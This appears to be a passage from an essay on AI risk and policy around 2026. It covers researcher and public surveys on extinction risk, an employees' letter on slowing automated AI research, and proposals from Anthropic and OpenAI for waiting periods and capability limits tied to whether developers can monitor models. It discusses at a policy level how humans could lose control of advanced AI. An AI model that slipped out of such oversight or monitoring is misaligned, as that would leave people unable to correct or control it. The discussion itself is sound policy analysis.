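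### What researchers and the public think

Most people who know AI well are neither wholly optimistic nor wholly pessimistic about it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About a third of the whole sample was therefore both optimistic on balance and seriously worried. Of those who were pessimistic on balance, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

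The typical estimate of the chance of extinction, or something equally bad, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Averages were between 15% and 20%, according to Noahpinion, because a minority gave very high figures. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

Grace and colleagues surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% saw a chance that high, depending on the question. Alexander suspects that the figures would be even higher today, which is plausible after the events of this summer, but nobody has published a similar survey conducted since 2024.

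Researchers are good judges of what AI can do now, but being able to build it gives them no special expertise in predicting its effects or how governments, criminals or markets will respond. Their answers are better evidence that people other than cranks and salesmen worry about extinction than of how likely extinction is.

The public is more worried and less hopeful. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. But in Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or other advanced technology as the country's most important problem. The experiments by Battiston and colleagues also suggested that people can worry about AI without being moved to act.

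### The dispute over slowing down

The employees' letter in July asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but left open whether anyone should use them. This was less than many of its critics supposed it asked for. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this limited request was why so many people could sign the letter, since they didn't have to agree on how large the danger was or when to act.

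Positions hardened in August, as details of the swarm came out. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving said it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading company to work on capabilities. Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding a pause, and quoted their own promises. OpenAI, for instance, had said in 2025 it would halt development if its models reached a "critical" level of capability before it had strong safeguards.

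Much of the dispute came from different expectations of how fast AI would advance without a limit. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's". Suppose a sceptic expects AI to advance at one and a half times today's speed and opposes any limit, while a signatory expects ten times and wants to cap it at three. The signatory's cap would still let AI advance twice as fast as the sceptic expects. The two may well agree about how fast AI should advance and disagree only about whether it needs a limit.

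By late November the companies had specific proposals. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new model, using it themselves or selling it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

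Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The industry would raise these limits as safeguards improved. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody understood it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

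A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, but would not limit how much a model could gain in each. OpenAI's limits would stop a large jump until the safeguards were ready, but a company with those safeguards could go through many rounds quickly. A law could combine the two plans, since they would restrain different things.

Voluntary steps are hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, and that the company will decide for itself when its security is good enough. The products that bring in money came out as usual, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Independent evaluators inside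 the company could check the rest, if Anthropic let them report freely.

Both sides mostly use "progress" in the narrow sense. When Altman announced the proposal, he wrote that monitoring and alignment would soon be the "limiters on progress", as if they were not progress themselves. He added that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Andreessen also identifies progress with acceleration, but draws the opposite conclusion. Crawford is an exception because he counts AI safety mechanisms as progress in AI. Kokotajlo comes close to Crawford's view when he says that avoiding the risks is how people will get the benefits.

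OpenAI now wants to measure progress in the narrow sense. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked companies to agree on shared measures of AI progress, and OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better models have lower perplexity. This may be a practical way to decide when a limit applies. But a company that spent a year making its models easier to monitor, without making them better at predicting text, would have made no progress by that measure.
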